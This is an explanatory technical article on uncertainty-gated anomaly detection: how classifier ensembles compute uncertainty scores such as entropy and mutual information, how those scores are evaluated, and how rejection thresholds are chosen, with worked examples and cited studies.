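# Uncertainty-gated anomaly detection: sending uncertain inputs to an anomaly class instead of forcing a label

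## Why a classifier needs a way to say "none of these"

Uncertainty-gated anomaly detection is a method for handling inputs that belong to none of the classes a classifier has learned. A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph or a set of sensor readings, to one class on a fixed list. It learns from labelled examples, and a class with such examples in the training data is a known class. An ordinary classifier is a forced-choice classifier, which means it assigns every input to a known class. Under uncertainty gating, an engineer trains several classifiers, called the members of an ensemble, on the same task. The engineer then measures the members' combined uncertainty about each input and adds a rule that labels the input "anomaly" when that uncertainty is too high.

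A classifier needs a "none of these" option because the inputs it receives in use are messier than its training data. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the example of a food classifier to which users upload selfies. A forced-choice classifier has to label each selfie as a dish. That mistake does little harm, but a driving or diagnostic system can fail in the same way, with nothing in the output to show the error.

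### A cat-or-dog classifier and an aeroplane

Suppose a neural network has learned from photographs of cats and dogs. For each photograph it computes two raw scores, called logits, which a function called softmax converts into probabilities:

$$p_{dog} = \frac{e^{z_{dog}}}{e^{z_{cat}} + e^{z_{dog}}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_{dog} - z_{cat})}}$$

The probability of "cat" is whatever remains, so the two always sum to one, which leaves no probability for "neither". The right-hand form of the equation also shows that only the difference between the scores matters. A clear photograph of a dog might score 1 for cat and 5 for dog, which gives "dog" a probability of 98%. An aeroplane might score much lower on both, with −6 for cat and −2 for dog, but the difference is still 4, so "dog" again gets 98%. If the aeroplane scored −2.1 for cat and −2.0 for dog, "dog" would get 52%.

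The network's confidence in its label for the aeroplane may be near 50% or near 100%, depending on the features it relies on. Training rewards features that separate cats from dogs, and gives the network no reason to learn what separates animals from aircraft. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a cat-dog classifier may confidently misclassify an aeroplane that has features useful for telling the two animals apart. For example, a network that recognises dogs by their long snouts may label an aeroplane a dog because of its nose.

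Real networks can assign a high probability to a label even when the input belongs to none of their classes. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits. The top digit received an average probability of 91%, compared with the 10% it would get if all ten digits were equally likely. They attribute this to the exponential in the softmax, which turns small differences in score into large differences in probability. In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2016) describe a network with 1,000 known classes that labelled a picture of rocks "baseball" with a probability of only 0.15, but gave the same label with a probability of 1.0 to an artificial image that no person would take for a baseball.

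### The gate as a rule

An uncertainty gate needs a score *u(x)* that is high when the classifier's output for input *x* is uncertain, and a threshold *τ*. The rule is then:

$$\text{output}(x) = \begin{cases} \text{anomaly} & \text{if } u(x) > \tau \\ \text{the most probable known class} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The simplest uncertainty score is one minus the top probability. With a threshold of 0.2, the rule labels the aeroplane at 52% an anomaly because it scores 0.48, but still labels the aeroplane at 98% a dog because it scores only 0.02. "Anomaly" is an extra label that the rule assigns, so training the classifier requires no examples of anomalies.

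Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, describe any such system as a predictor paired with a rejector. They would call the uncertainty gate a dependent rejector, because it uses the predictor's output. This makes it easy to add to an existing classifier, but it can be no better than the uncertainty score it uses. The alternative is a separate filter that compares each input with the training data before the classifier runs. This filter can reject unusual inputs, but without the classifier's output it typically can't identify ordinary-looking inputs that the classifier is likely to misclassify.

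### Ambiguity and novelty

One of two reasons to decline an input is that it could belong to several known classes, as with a blurred photograph of a small furry animal at dusk. This is called ambiguity rejection. More training data may not help, according to Hendrickx and colleagues, because the input may not contain the information needed to settle the label, or the chosen type of model may be too simple to draw the true boundary between the classes.

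Novelty rejection means declining to label an input because it resembles little or nothing in the training data, as with the aeroplane. Novel inputs occur because no training set covers every situation, sensors break, conditions drift over time, and attackers sometimes construct inputs to mislead the classifier.

An uncertainty gate gives the blurred photograph and the aeroplane the same anomaly label, but whoever reviews them may need to handle them differently. The reviewer can resolve the photograph by choosing between two existing labels, while the aeroplane may need a new class.

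Some methods distinguish ambiguous inputs from novel ones. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction, which tests each label in turn. The procedure labels the new input "cat", measures how strange that pair is compared with earlier examples, and drops the label if only a very small share of examples are at least as strange. It then does the same with "dog". It rejects the input as ambiguous if both labels remain, or as novel if neither does.

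### What neighbouring fields ask

Several research fields study unfamiliar inputs, but their goals differ. In anomaly detection, as Yang and colleagues describe it, the engineer defines what counts as "normal" and checks only whether an input departs from it. A detector for faulty parts on an assembly line, for example, doesn't need to sort the good parts into classes. Li and colleagues note that an anomaly may come from a sparse region of the training distribution rather than from a new source. A hairless cat is unusual among photographs of cats, but "cat" is still the right label.

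Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of identifying inputs that come from a different source than the training data. Taken literally, this includes a cartoon cat given to a network trained on photographs, even though "cat" is still the correct label. Most work in the field focuses on inputs from new classes, for which no known label can be correct.

In open-set recognition, a classifier must correctly classify inputs from known classes and reject inputs from classes never seen in training. A typical test uses a classifier trained on six of the ten handwritten digits and presents it with all ten. According to the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), selective classification, by contrast, deals with uncertain predictions on inputs from the training distribution, which puts it close to ambiguity rejection.

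Yang and colleagues regarded open-set recognition and OOD detection as largely interchangeable for classification, differing mainly in their benchmarks. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) later concluded in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* that the boundary between the two has effectively disappeared in research on models that link images with text. In that research, the user supplies the known classes as words, and an OOD input is one that belongs to none of them, even if the model was trained on many similar images. Despite its name, uncertainty-gated anomaly detection is a form of open-set recognition, because it has to classify inputs from the known classes correctly as well as flag the rest.

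### Measuring a gate

One table of counts is enough to define the usual measures. The table here divides 1,000 invented test inputs, 100 true anomalies and 900 from known classes, into three bands by uncertainty score.

| Uncertainty score | True anomalies | Known-class inputs |
|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 9 |
| Medium | 30 | 36 |
| Low | 20 | 855 |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

If the threshold lies between the low and medium bands, the gate flags 80 anomalies and 45 known-class inputs. Then:

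- The detection rate, the share of true anomalies that the gate flags, is 80/100, or 80%. Another name for it is recall on the anomaly class.
- The false-flag rate, the share of known-class inputs that the gate wrongly flags, is 45/900, or 5%.
- Flag precision, the share of flagged inputs that are true anomalies, is 80/125, or 64%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of flag precision and detection rate, 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80), or about 0.71. It is high only when both are high.
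- Coverage, the share of all inputs that receive a known-class label, is 875/1,000, or 87.5%.

Raising the threshold so that the gate flags only the high band cuts the false-flag rate to 1% and increases flag precision to 85%, but it also lowers the detection rate to 50% and F1 to 0.63.

Flag precision also depends on how common anomalies are. If there were 10 anomalies instead of 100, spread over the bands in the same proportions, the original threshold would produce 8 correct flags and the same 45 false ones. Precision would fall to 15%, even though the detection rate and the false-flag rate would stay the same. Plain accuracy is an even worse guide, because a program that never flags anything would be correct on 90% of the inputs in the table above.

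AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. The curve plots detection rate against false-flag rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random known-class input, with ties counted as half. The table contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs. The anomaly is in a higher band in 70,200 of them, and the two share a band in 18,630. Treating shared bands as ties gives an AUROC of (70,200 + 9,315)/90,000, or about 0.88. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on how rare anomalies are, so a gate with an excellent AUROC can still produce mostly false flags.

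Papers differ on which group they count as "positive", so their published figures need to be read with some care. Yang and colleagues describe anomaly-detection benchmarks that treat the normal inputs as positive. Swapping the groups changes precision and F1 but not AUROC.

### From Chow's reject option to OpenMax

The reject option dates from 1957, when Chow's *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* worked out how a machine should read printed characters on business documents such as cheques, where worn print and electrical noise could make one character look like another. The design has one channel for each character, one more for rejection, and a network that compares their outputs. The machine must identify the character or "reject if the data are ambiguous", according to the text reprinted in Agrawala (1977), *Machine Recognition of Patterns*. The mathematics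 does not allow for a character missing from the list, because the prior probabilities of the listed characters sum to one.

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, restated the rule that a classifier should reject an input when the highest class probability given that input falls below a cut-off, which reflects how bad an error is compared with a rejection. If the probabilities are correct, no other rule with the same error rate rejects fewer inputs. The rule still rejects some inputs that would have been labelled correctly.

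In Chow's example with two bell-shaped classes, suppose the classes are equally common, with means of 0 and 4 and a standard deviation of 1, and the rule requires a probability of at least 90%. The rule then rejects measurements between about 1.45 and 2.55, where the classes overlap, but accepts a measurement of 10 with near certainty, even though that is far outside what either class normally produces.

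Hendrycks and Gimpel later applied the same kind of rule to unfamiliar inputs, using the top softmax probability of a single network. The survey *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". Hendrycks and Gimpel found that the probability is a poor measure of confidence on its own but is often useful for ranking inputs. The digit network that gave noise an average top probability of 91% usually gave real digits a higher one, and the AUROC for separating the two was 0.90. The AUROC was 0.95 for separating small colour photographs of ten kinds of object from photographs of scenes, using a network trained on the object photographs. The results were much weaker when the new source resembled the old one. For a network that labelled parts of speech in newspaper text, the AUROC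 for separating that text from weblogs was 0.61.

Bendale and Boult were more critical of softmax thresholds, arguing that they reject uncertain predictions rather than unknown classes, and that only a small fraction of unknown inputs receive probabilities low enough to be rejected. Their replacement for softmax, OpenMax, also uses distance. For each known class, it stores the average raw scores of the training images that the network classified correctly, along with a statistical model of the largest distances from that average. OpenMax then measures how far a new image's scores are from the averages of the highest-scoring classes. The further they are from a class's average, the more of that class's score it transfers to an extra "unknown" class.

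Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 80,000 images: 50,000 from the 1,000 known classes, 15,000 from other classes, and 15,000 "fooling" images that earlier researchers had generated to draw high probabilities from a network. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with its best threshold, about 4% of the test set, and 9,847 more than softmax with no threshold. The mix of images favoured OpenMax, since half of those outside the known classes were designed to defeat softmax. OpenMax also rejects any image whose top probability is too low, because an image from a class close to a known one, such as an unfamiliar species of shark, may produce weak scores in a normal-looking pattern.

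*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the subject, still recommends model uncertainty as the first choice for detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, with the top class probability or the entropy of the class probabilities as the score. Li and colleagues counter that uncertainty about which known label fits an input does not show whether the input is OOD.

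## How an ensemble's outputs become an uncertainty score

Each member of an ensemble gives its own set of class probabilities for an input, so an uncertainty score can use both the average of these probabilities and the differences between them. The differences are useful because two members that label cats and dogs equally well may still give different probabilities for an aeroplane.

### How members come to differ

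An ensemble's members must differ, because identical members would add nothing to a single network. The usual method for neural networks is the deep ensemble, in which all members have the same design and training data but different random seeds. The seed determines a network's starting weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the order in which it sees small batches of examples. According to *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024), this randomness is enough to lead members to different solutions.

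Another option is to train each member on a random subset of the examples or input features. An engineer can also combine different types of model, such as a decision tree and a neural network. Monte Carlo dropout is a substitute that takes less computation because it needs only one network. It runs each input through the network several times, switching off a random selection of units each time, and treats each pass as a member.

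A deep ensemble shows how much predictions depend on the seed, but not how much they would change with different training data. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) compared the two effects. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, Jain and Bates made 25 versions of the training data by giving the examples random weights, and trained 25 networks with different seeds on each version. They split the networks' disagreement into a part due to the seeds and a part due to the data. The data part was 11% as large as the seed part. It was 30% as large for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, 37% for news articles sorted by topic, and 66% for skin lesions, which had only 900 training images. Different seeds produce most of the disagreement, but an ensemble that never varies the data leaves out a substantial part of it when examples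 are scarce.

Members should agree near the training data because training pushes all of them towards the same labels on the same examples. Far from those examples, a member's output depends on the features it happened to learn. A member that relies on snouts might label the aeroplane a dog, while one that relies on pointed ears might label it a cat because of its tail fin. However, training doesn't require members to disagree on unfamiliar inputs. If they all rely on snouts, they may all label the aeroplane a dog with high confidence, and no score based on their probabilities will reveal the mistake.

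### Four scores and a worked example

Suppose an ensemble has *M* members and *K* known classes, and member *m* gives class *k* the probability $p_{m,k}$. The ensemble's own probability for the class is the average:

$$\bar p_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_{m,k}$$

Two of the scores below use entropy, which measures how evenly a set of probabilities is spread:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k$$

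Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and reaches its maximum, ln *K*, when all classes are equally likely. The four common scores are:

- **Maximum probability**, subtracted from one: $1 - \max_k \bar p_k$.
- **Predictive entropy**, the entropy of the averaged probabilities: $H(\bar p)$.
- **Mutual information**, predictive entropy minus the members' average entropy: $H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)$.
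- **Variance**, the spread of the members' probabilities around their average, summed over classes: $\sum_k \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (p_{m,k} - \bar p_k)^2$.

Mutual information is a term from information theory. If we pick an ensemble member at random and draw a label according to its probabilities, mutual information is the average amount by which knowing which member we picked reduces uncertainty about the label. The score is zero if all members give the same probabilities, because knowing the member then doesn't help.

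The table shows the scores for an ensemble of two members. Each pair of numbers gives one member's percentages for dog and cat.

| Members' outputs | 1 − maximum probability | Predictive entropy | Average member entropy | Mutual information | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95/5 and 95/5 | 0.050 | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0 | 0 |
| 50/50 and 50/50 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| 95/5 and 5/95 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.199 | 0.495 | 0.405 |
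| 95/5 and 60/40 | 0.225 | 0.533 | 0.436 | 0.097 | 0.061 |

In the second and third rows, the averaged probabilities are 50/50, so maximum probability and predictive entropy are the same in both cases. Mutual information distinguishes them because it is zero when both members give 50/50 probabilities and 0.495 when each gives a high probability to a different label.

### Which kind of rejection each score serves

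Rearranging the definition of mutual information splits the total uncertainty into two parts:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H(p_m)}_{\text{ambiguity}} + \underbrace{\text{mutual information}}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

Researchers usually call the first part aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the data themselves, and the second part epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes this split as standard both for detecting OOD inputs and for deciding when a classifier should abstain.

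On this reading, average member entropy suits ambiguity rejection, because a blurred photograph should make every member spread its probability across classes, as in the second row of the table. Mutual information and variance suit novelty rejection, because they are high only when members differ, as they might on the aeroplane. Predictive entropy and maximum probability respond to both kinds of input, so a gate that uses either will flag the blurred photograph as well as the aeroplane.

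If the aim is to avoid mistakes on known classes, the gate should use total uncertainty. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, prove that it is optimal to reject inputs in order of expected loss, highest first. When every mistake carries the same loss, the ensemble's estimate of expected loss is one minus its maximum probability, which gives Chow's rule applied to averaged probabilities. They tested this with 20 decision trees that predicted the type of forest growing on a plot of land. Averaged over all rejection rates, the error on accepted inputs was about 20% with maximum probability, 23% with predictive entropy and 28% with mutual information. Mutual information did worst because it is low when every member is equally undecided, even though mistakes are likely on those inputs.

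### Which score best separates unfamiliar inputs

Mutual information performed best in an OOD test by Hofman and colleagues. They trained five networks on CIFAR-10 and compared three measures of disagreement on images from three other sources. The third measure, label disagreement, is zero whenever all members choose the same class, however much their confidence differs. The table gives each measure's AUROC, averaged over three runs.

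| Source of OOD images | Mutual information | Variance | Label disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (photographs of other objects) | 0.860 | 0.852 | 0.762 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.856 | 0.846 | 0.758 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.872 | 0.868 | 0.776 |

Mutual information leads variance by 0.01 or less. The test shows that mutual information is a good way to measure disagreement, but it doesn't show that disagreement is a better signal than total uncertainty, because it did not include predictive entropy or maximum probability. Variance fell much further behind in a test with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and Monte Carlo dropout, where mutual information had an AUROC of 0.969 for house numbers and variance had 0.580.

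A likely reason is that variance has little room to grow when probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, point out that if a class has an average probability of $\bar p_k$, its variance can't exceed $\bar p_k(1-\bar p_k)$. For a class that averages 1%, the limit is about 0.01, however strongly the members disagree. They show that dividing each class's variance by twice its average probability, then adding up the results, gives a close approximation to mutual information when disagreement is small:

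$$\text{mutual information} \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\text{variance}_k}{\bar p_k}$$

For the last row of the worked example, the approximation gives 0.088, compared with the exact 0.097.

Toure and Stephens also compared mutual information with maximum probability on hospital records. They trained five networks on 44 measurements from about 40,000 adult intensive-care admissions to predict whether each patient would die. They tested whether the scores could separate 5,357 newborn admissions from adult ones. To keep age from identifying the newborns, they replaced it with the adult average. The AUROC was 0.701 for maximum probability, 0.752 for mutual information, 0.750 for variance and 0.753 for their approximation.

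These figures come from a single ensemble, so the differences between the last three mean little. The advantage over maximum probability is more reliable, because it also appeared in five runs of a Bayesian network, which learns a distribution over weights and samples its members from that distribution. There the AUROC was 0.802 for mutual information and 0.688 for maximum probability. The newborns came from a population that the networks had never seen, but "survives" and "dies" are still the correct labels for them, so they were not a new class in the open-set sense.

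Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, left three of the ten classes out of training, for both CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits, and measured how well each part of the uncertainty identified images from those classes. In many of their comparisons across networks of different sizes, average member entropy did better than mutual information, contrary to the standard reading. An image from an unseen class can leave every member undecided in the same way, much as an ambiguous image does.

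How the ensemble members are obtained can also change which score works better. Toure and Stephens graded diabetic eye disease from photographs and measured how often serious cases were mistaken for mild ones, averaged over different rates of referral to a doctor. With a Bayesian network, mutual information gave a better result than predictive entropy (0.436 against 0.604, where lower is safer). With Monte Carlo dropout, entropy did better (0.249 against 0.425).

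### Cheaper members from a pretrained model

A deep ensemble is expensive when each member is a large pretrained model, meaning one that has already learned general features from a huge collection of text or images. Singular value ensembles, which Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles*, let members share most of their weights. The method starts by factoring each of the model's weight matrices into three parts:

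$$W = U \Sigma V^{\top}$$

The columns of *U* and *V* are directions in the model's internal representation, and the diagonal matrix Σ holds the singular values, which set each direction's weight. All members share the same fixed *U* and *V*, but each has its own Σ, small offsets and final classification layer. The copies of Σ initially differ by random amounts of about 1%, and training increases the differences.

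For eight members built on BERT, a language model, this adds 1% to the number of weights, compared with 700% for a deep ensemble. It saves little computation at prediction time, because the input must still pass through the model once per member.

Engineers need to choose the starting difference between members carefully. In a test on photographs of 102 kinds of flower, members that started identical stayed identical, and their mutual information was zero. Starting differences between 0.1% and 1% gave an accuracy of about 95%. At 10%, mutual information was more than twice as high, but accuracy fell to 76%. More disagreement therefore doesn't indicate a better ensemble, since damaging the members can also increase it.

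Turkoglu and colleagues also tested OOD detection, with four members trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 as the source of unfamiliar images. With maximum probability as the score, the AUROC was 0.766 for a single network, 0.792 for a deep ensemble and 0.816 for a singular value ensemble. In a separate single run, they compared the other two scores:

| Ensemble | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
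|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.819 | 0.825 |
| Singular value ensemble | 0.839 | 0.827 |

Each score was best in one comparison, by a small margin. The typical size of the scores also differed greatly between the ensembles. On images from the known classes, average mutual information was 0.110 for the deep ensemble and 0.007 for the singular value ensemble, so a threshold suited to one would be useless for the other.

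The savings depend on starting from a good pretrained model. When Turkoglu and colleagues started from random weights instead, the singular value ensemble performed worst of all the methods, because its fixed directions carried no useful information.

### Does mutual information measure lack of knowledge?

Ensemble members tend to agree more as training data grow, which fits the usual argument for mutual information, that it measures a lack of knowledge that more data can reduce. But *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) offers a proof that mutual information is inconsistent with defining epistemic uncertainty as the part that can be reduced.

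Mutual information also lacks several properties that a measure of ignorance ought to have, according to a 2023 analysis summarised in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026). One is that the score should be highest under complete ignorance. Suppose there are two classes and an ensemble so large that its members' probabilities for "dog" are spread evenly from 0 to 1, which is one way to represent knowing nothing. Mutual information is then only 0.193. If half the members were certain of "dog" and half were certain of "cat", it would be 0.693, so the score is higher when two confident groups disagree than when the ensemble represents complete ignorance.

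Another objection to mutual information is that the same spread in probabilities can produce different scores. Two members that give "dog" 60% and 40% score 0.020, while two that give it 99% and 79%, also 20 points apart, score 0.062. Toure and Stephens defend this behaviour because without it, disagreement about rare classes would vanish from the score, as it does with variance. Jain and Bates similarly argue that when members disagree, there is more to learn if the true answer is nearly certain than if it is a coin toss.

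According to the same summary, mutual information can also fail to rise when members' predictions spread out around an unchanged average. This conflicts with Hofman and colleagues' derivation that such a spread can never lower it. The worked example fits their result, since moving two members from 50/50 to 95/5 and 5/95 raised the score from 0 to 0.495.

A more serious problem for a gate is that all the members can make the same mistake. Mutual information measures only how far members are from their own average. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) shows that their average distance from a separate reference prediction is the mutual information plus a "systematic gap" between the ensemble's average and the reference. If every member gives the aeroplane a 98% probability of being a dog, mutual information is zero, however large that gap is.

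Training can also make it harder to separate ambiguity from disagreement. Toure and Stephens replaced between 10% and 50% of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones, which makes the labels less predictable without changing the images. Ideally, this would raise average member entropy and leave mutual information unchanged. In Bayesian networks trained from scratch, mutual information changed by at most 0.04% for every 1% rise in average member entropy. When they kept a pretrained network fixed and trained only a Bayesian final layer, it changed by between 0.7% and 1.8%. With this popular shortcut, high mutual information may therefore reflect noisy labels rather than novelty.

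It is safer to treat mutual information as a measure of disagreement among the ensemble's members, which is sometimes caused by lack of knowledge. Finding out whether it helps a particular gate requires testing on anomalies like those the gate is likely to receive.

### How many members, and would one larger network do?

The compute and memory a deep ensemble needs grow in proportion to its size, because each member must be trained, stored and run on every input separately. The 2017 paper that introduced deep ensembles tested between 5 and 15 members. *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* reports that five members were already clearly better than one, and that going beyond ten added little.

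The number of ensemble members needed depends on the task. Turkoglu and colleagues found that four were enough for the flower photographs. On school science questions, increasing the number from 1 to 16 raised accuracy only from 83.2% to 85.8%, but cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 12.1 percentage points to 3.8.

Scoring with mutual information is another reason to use more members. Christensen and colleagues note that mutual information can't exceed the logarithm of the number of members or the number of classes, whichever is smaller. With ten classes, predictive entropy can reach 2.30, but the mutual information from two members can't exceed 0.69. Small ensembles also underestimate the disagreement that a very large one would show, because the average of a few members follows those members too closely. Christensen and colleagues reduce this bias with a correction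 that recalculates the score with each member left out in turn, which requires no extra training.

The limits are tightest when members are confident. Suppose every member is certain the input is a dog except one, which gives "dog" 99%. For two classes, Christensen and colleagues prove that this pattern gives the most disagreement possible for so little total uncertainty. Even so, mutual information makes up only 11% of predictive entropy with two members, 22% with five and 29% with ten. The rest is average member entropy, so the two parts can't vary independently for such inputs. Large networks are often this confident. As Christensen and colleagues increased the size of each member from 4 million to 41 million weights, mutual information's share fell to about 20%. Detection of the missing classes still improved, as it did when they added members.

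If larger networks also improve detection, an engineer might prefer to spend the money on one large network instead of an ensemble. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) argued for this in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* They found that a single wide network could match an ensemble of four smaller ones in accuracy and in the quality of its probabilities, and that both improved on a single small network for largely the same images.

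Abe and colleagues also tested whether disagreement between members adds information beyond their individual uncertainty. As expected, ensembles of five disagreed more on images from a new source than on familiar ones. But the difference almost disappeared among images on which the individual members were equally uncertain. This suggests that disagreement adds little information.

The unfamiliar images in those tests were newly collected, taken from another dataset or artificially corrupted, but they all belonged to known classes. The results therefore count against using ensembles to handle unfamiliar images of known classes, such as cats and dogs, but are much weaker evidence about unknown classes, such as aeroplanes. Christensen and colleagues did test on missing classes, but they varied the size and number of ensemble members without comparing an ensemble with a single network that used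 the same amount of compute. An engineer who has to choose can first train one larger network and use its maximum probability or entropy as the baseline that an ensemble has to beat.

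## Choosing the threshold

An uncertainty score ranks inputs, and the threshold determines how many of them the gate flags. Engineers can choose the threshold in five main ways, which require different information and limit different things.

| Method | What it needs | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Costs | The costs of a mistake and a rejection, and accurate class probabilities | Average cost on known classes |
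| Percentile | Held-out examples of the known classes | False-flag rate, approximately |
| Review budget | The number of inputs that reviewers can check | Number of flags |
| Conformal p-value | Held-out examples that resemble future known-class inputs | False-flag rate, on average |
| Stand-in anomalies | Examples that resemble future anomalies | Share of anomalies missed |

### Costs

Chow's rule comes from comparing two expected costs. Suppose a correct label costs nothing, a wrong label costs 1 and a rejection costs *d*. If the most probable class has probability *p*, accepting it is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so the average cost of accepting is 1 − *p*. Rejecting costs *d* whatever the true class is. It is therefore cheaper to reject when

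$$1 - p > d, \quad \text{which means} \quad p < 1 - d.$$

If a wrong diagnosis costs £1,000 and a specialist's check costs £50, then *d* is 0.05, and the rule rejects any input whose top probability is below 95%. When the uncertainty score is one minus the maximum probability, the threshold *τ* is *d*. With *K* classes, the top probability can't fall below 1/*K*, so the rule never rejects anything if *d* is 1 − 1/*K* or more. With two classes, the rule can therefore reject inputs only if a rejection costs less than half as much as a mistake.

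Other scores are harder to link to costs. With two classes, predictive entropy rises steadily as the top probability falls, so a cut-off of 95% corresponds to an entropy of 0.199. With ten classes, a top probability of 60% always means a 40% chance of a mistake, but the entropy is 0.67 if one other class has the remaining 40% and 1.50 if eight others share it equally. Mutual information is even less suitable, because it is zero whenever all members give the same probabilities, even if every member is undecided. For these scores, an engineer can use labelled held-out data to add up the cost of mistakes and rejections at each possible threshold, and choose the threshold with the lowest total cost.

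The same procedure helps when the probabilities are inaccurate. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if *d* is 0.2, the rule depends only on whether the probability exceeds 0.8, so confusing 0.88 with 0.96 doesn't change the decision. Errors do matter when they move the probability across the cut-off. If a network reports 97% on inputs that it labels correctly only 90% of the time, a gate with *d* = 0.05 accepts them at an average cost of 0.10, twice the cost of rejecting them. Hendrickx and colleagues therefore advise against Chow's rule when the probabilities are estimates, and prefer choosing the threshold from error rates measured at each setting.

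Often nobody can quantify how bad a mistake is. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes two alternatives. An engineer can set a maximum error rate among accepted inputs and maximise coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimise that error rate.

All these calculations assume that the true class is one of the network's classes. When the network labels the aeroplane a dog with 98% probability, the estimated loss from accepting that label is 0.02, but the actual loss is 1. The optimal rule changes when outliers are possible.

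### A percentile of known-class scores

The percentile method doesn't require the engineer to estimate how bad each kind of error is. It only requires examples of the known classes that were held out of training. With 1,000 held-out photographs of cats and dogs, the engineer sorts their uncertainty scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at the 950th. About 5% of future cat and dog photographs should then score above it. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) follows this common convention of accepting 95% of known data.

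The examples used to set the threshold must be held out from training because a network is usually more certain about examples it has trained on. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested thresholds in 96 settings covering images, text and documents. Thresholds meant to give a 10% false-flag rate gave 19.4% when set on training data and 10.0% when set on held-out data from the same source as the test data.

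Another rule sets the cut-off at the lowest confidence the classifier gave to any known-class example. *Known Meets Unknown* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of confidence threshold as the most popular method in open-set recognition. This rule accepts all the known examples, so a single blurred or mislabelled photograph can lower the cut-off so far that the gate flags almost nothing.

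The percentile method sets the threshold without using any anomalies, so it can't predict how many the gate will catch. Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025) report in *ASAT* that thresholds that accept 95% of known images miss between 32% and 91% of the OOD images when CIFAR-10 supplies the known classes in OpenOOD, a standard benchmark.

Researchers often report this share of missed anomalies as the "false-positive rate at 95% true-positive rate", counting known inputs as positive. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error, uses the same name but counts anomalies as positive, so its figure is the share of known inputs wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of anomalies. Setting that threshold requires scores for anomalies, which an engineer rarely has before deployment.

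### A review budget

Sometimes the fixed quantity is the reviewers' time. *Partial VOROS* (2025) gives the example of hospital alerts, where the number of staff limits how many patients they can attend to. If reviewers can check at most *κ* flagged inputs, the limit is:

$$(\text{anomalies} \times \text{detection rate}) + (\text{known inputs} \times \text{false-flag rate}) \le \kappa$$

Suppose 10,000 inputs include 100 anomalies and reviewers can check 200 flagged inputs. If the gate catches 80 anomalies, it can flag at most 120 normal inputs, so its false-flag rate can't exceed 1.2%.

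If all the inputs arrive together, the engineer can sort them by uncertainty and flag the top 200, which meets the budget exactly. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026) uses this approach to compare methods for predicting failures in graphics processors. Only the top 1% of scores trigger alerts, so each method produces a similar number of them. But the rule flags 1% of inputs even when nothing is wrong, and if 5% of inputs are anomalies, it can't catch more than a fifth of them.

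Choosing a threshold is harder when inputs arrive one at a time, because each must be classified before the rest arrive. A threshold based on past data allows immediate decisions, but the gate may still exceed its budget. In a test of cyberattack detection methods, *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) set thresholds on three test environments and applied them to seven others, with a budget of ten false alarms a day. Most methods that combined several sources of evidence averaged between 8.7 and 9.4 false alarms a day, but two averaged about 11. Every tuned method of this kind exceeded ten in at least two of the seven environments.

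Limiting false alarms also doesn't limit reviewers' total work. The paper's recommended method opened about 113 case files a day, of which fewer than seven were false alarms. It raised an alert for every user identity that an attack touched, so reviewers received more than four files for each attack detected.

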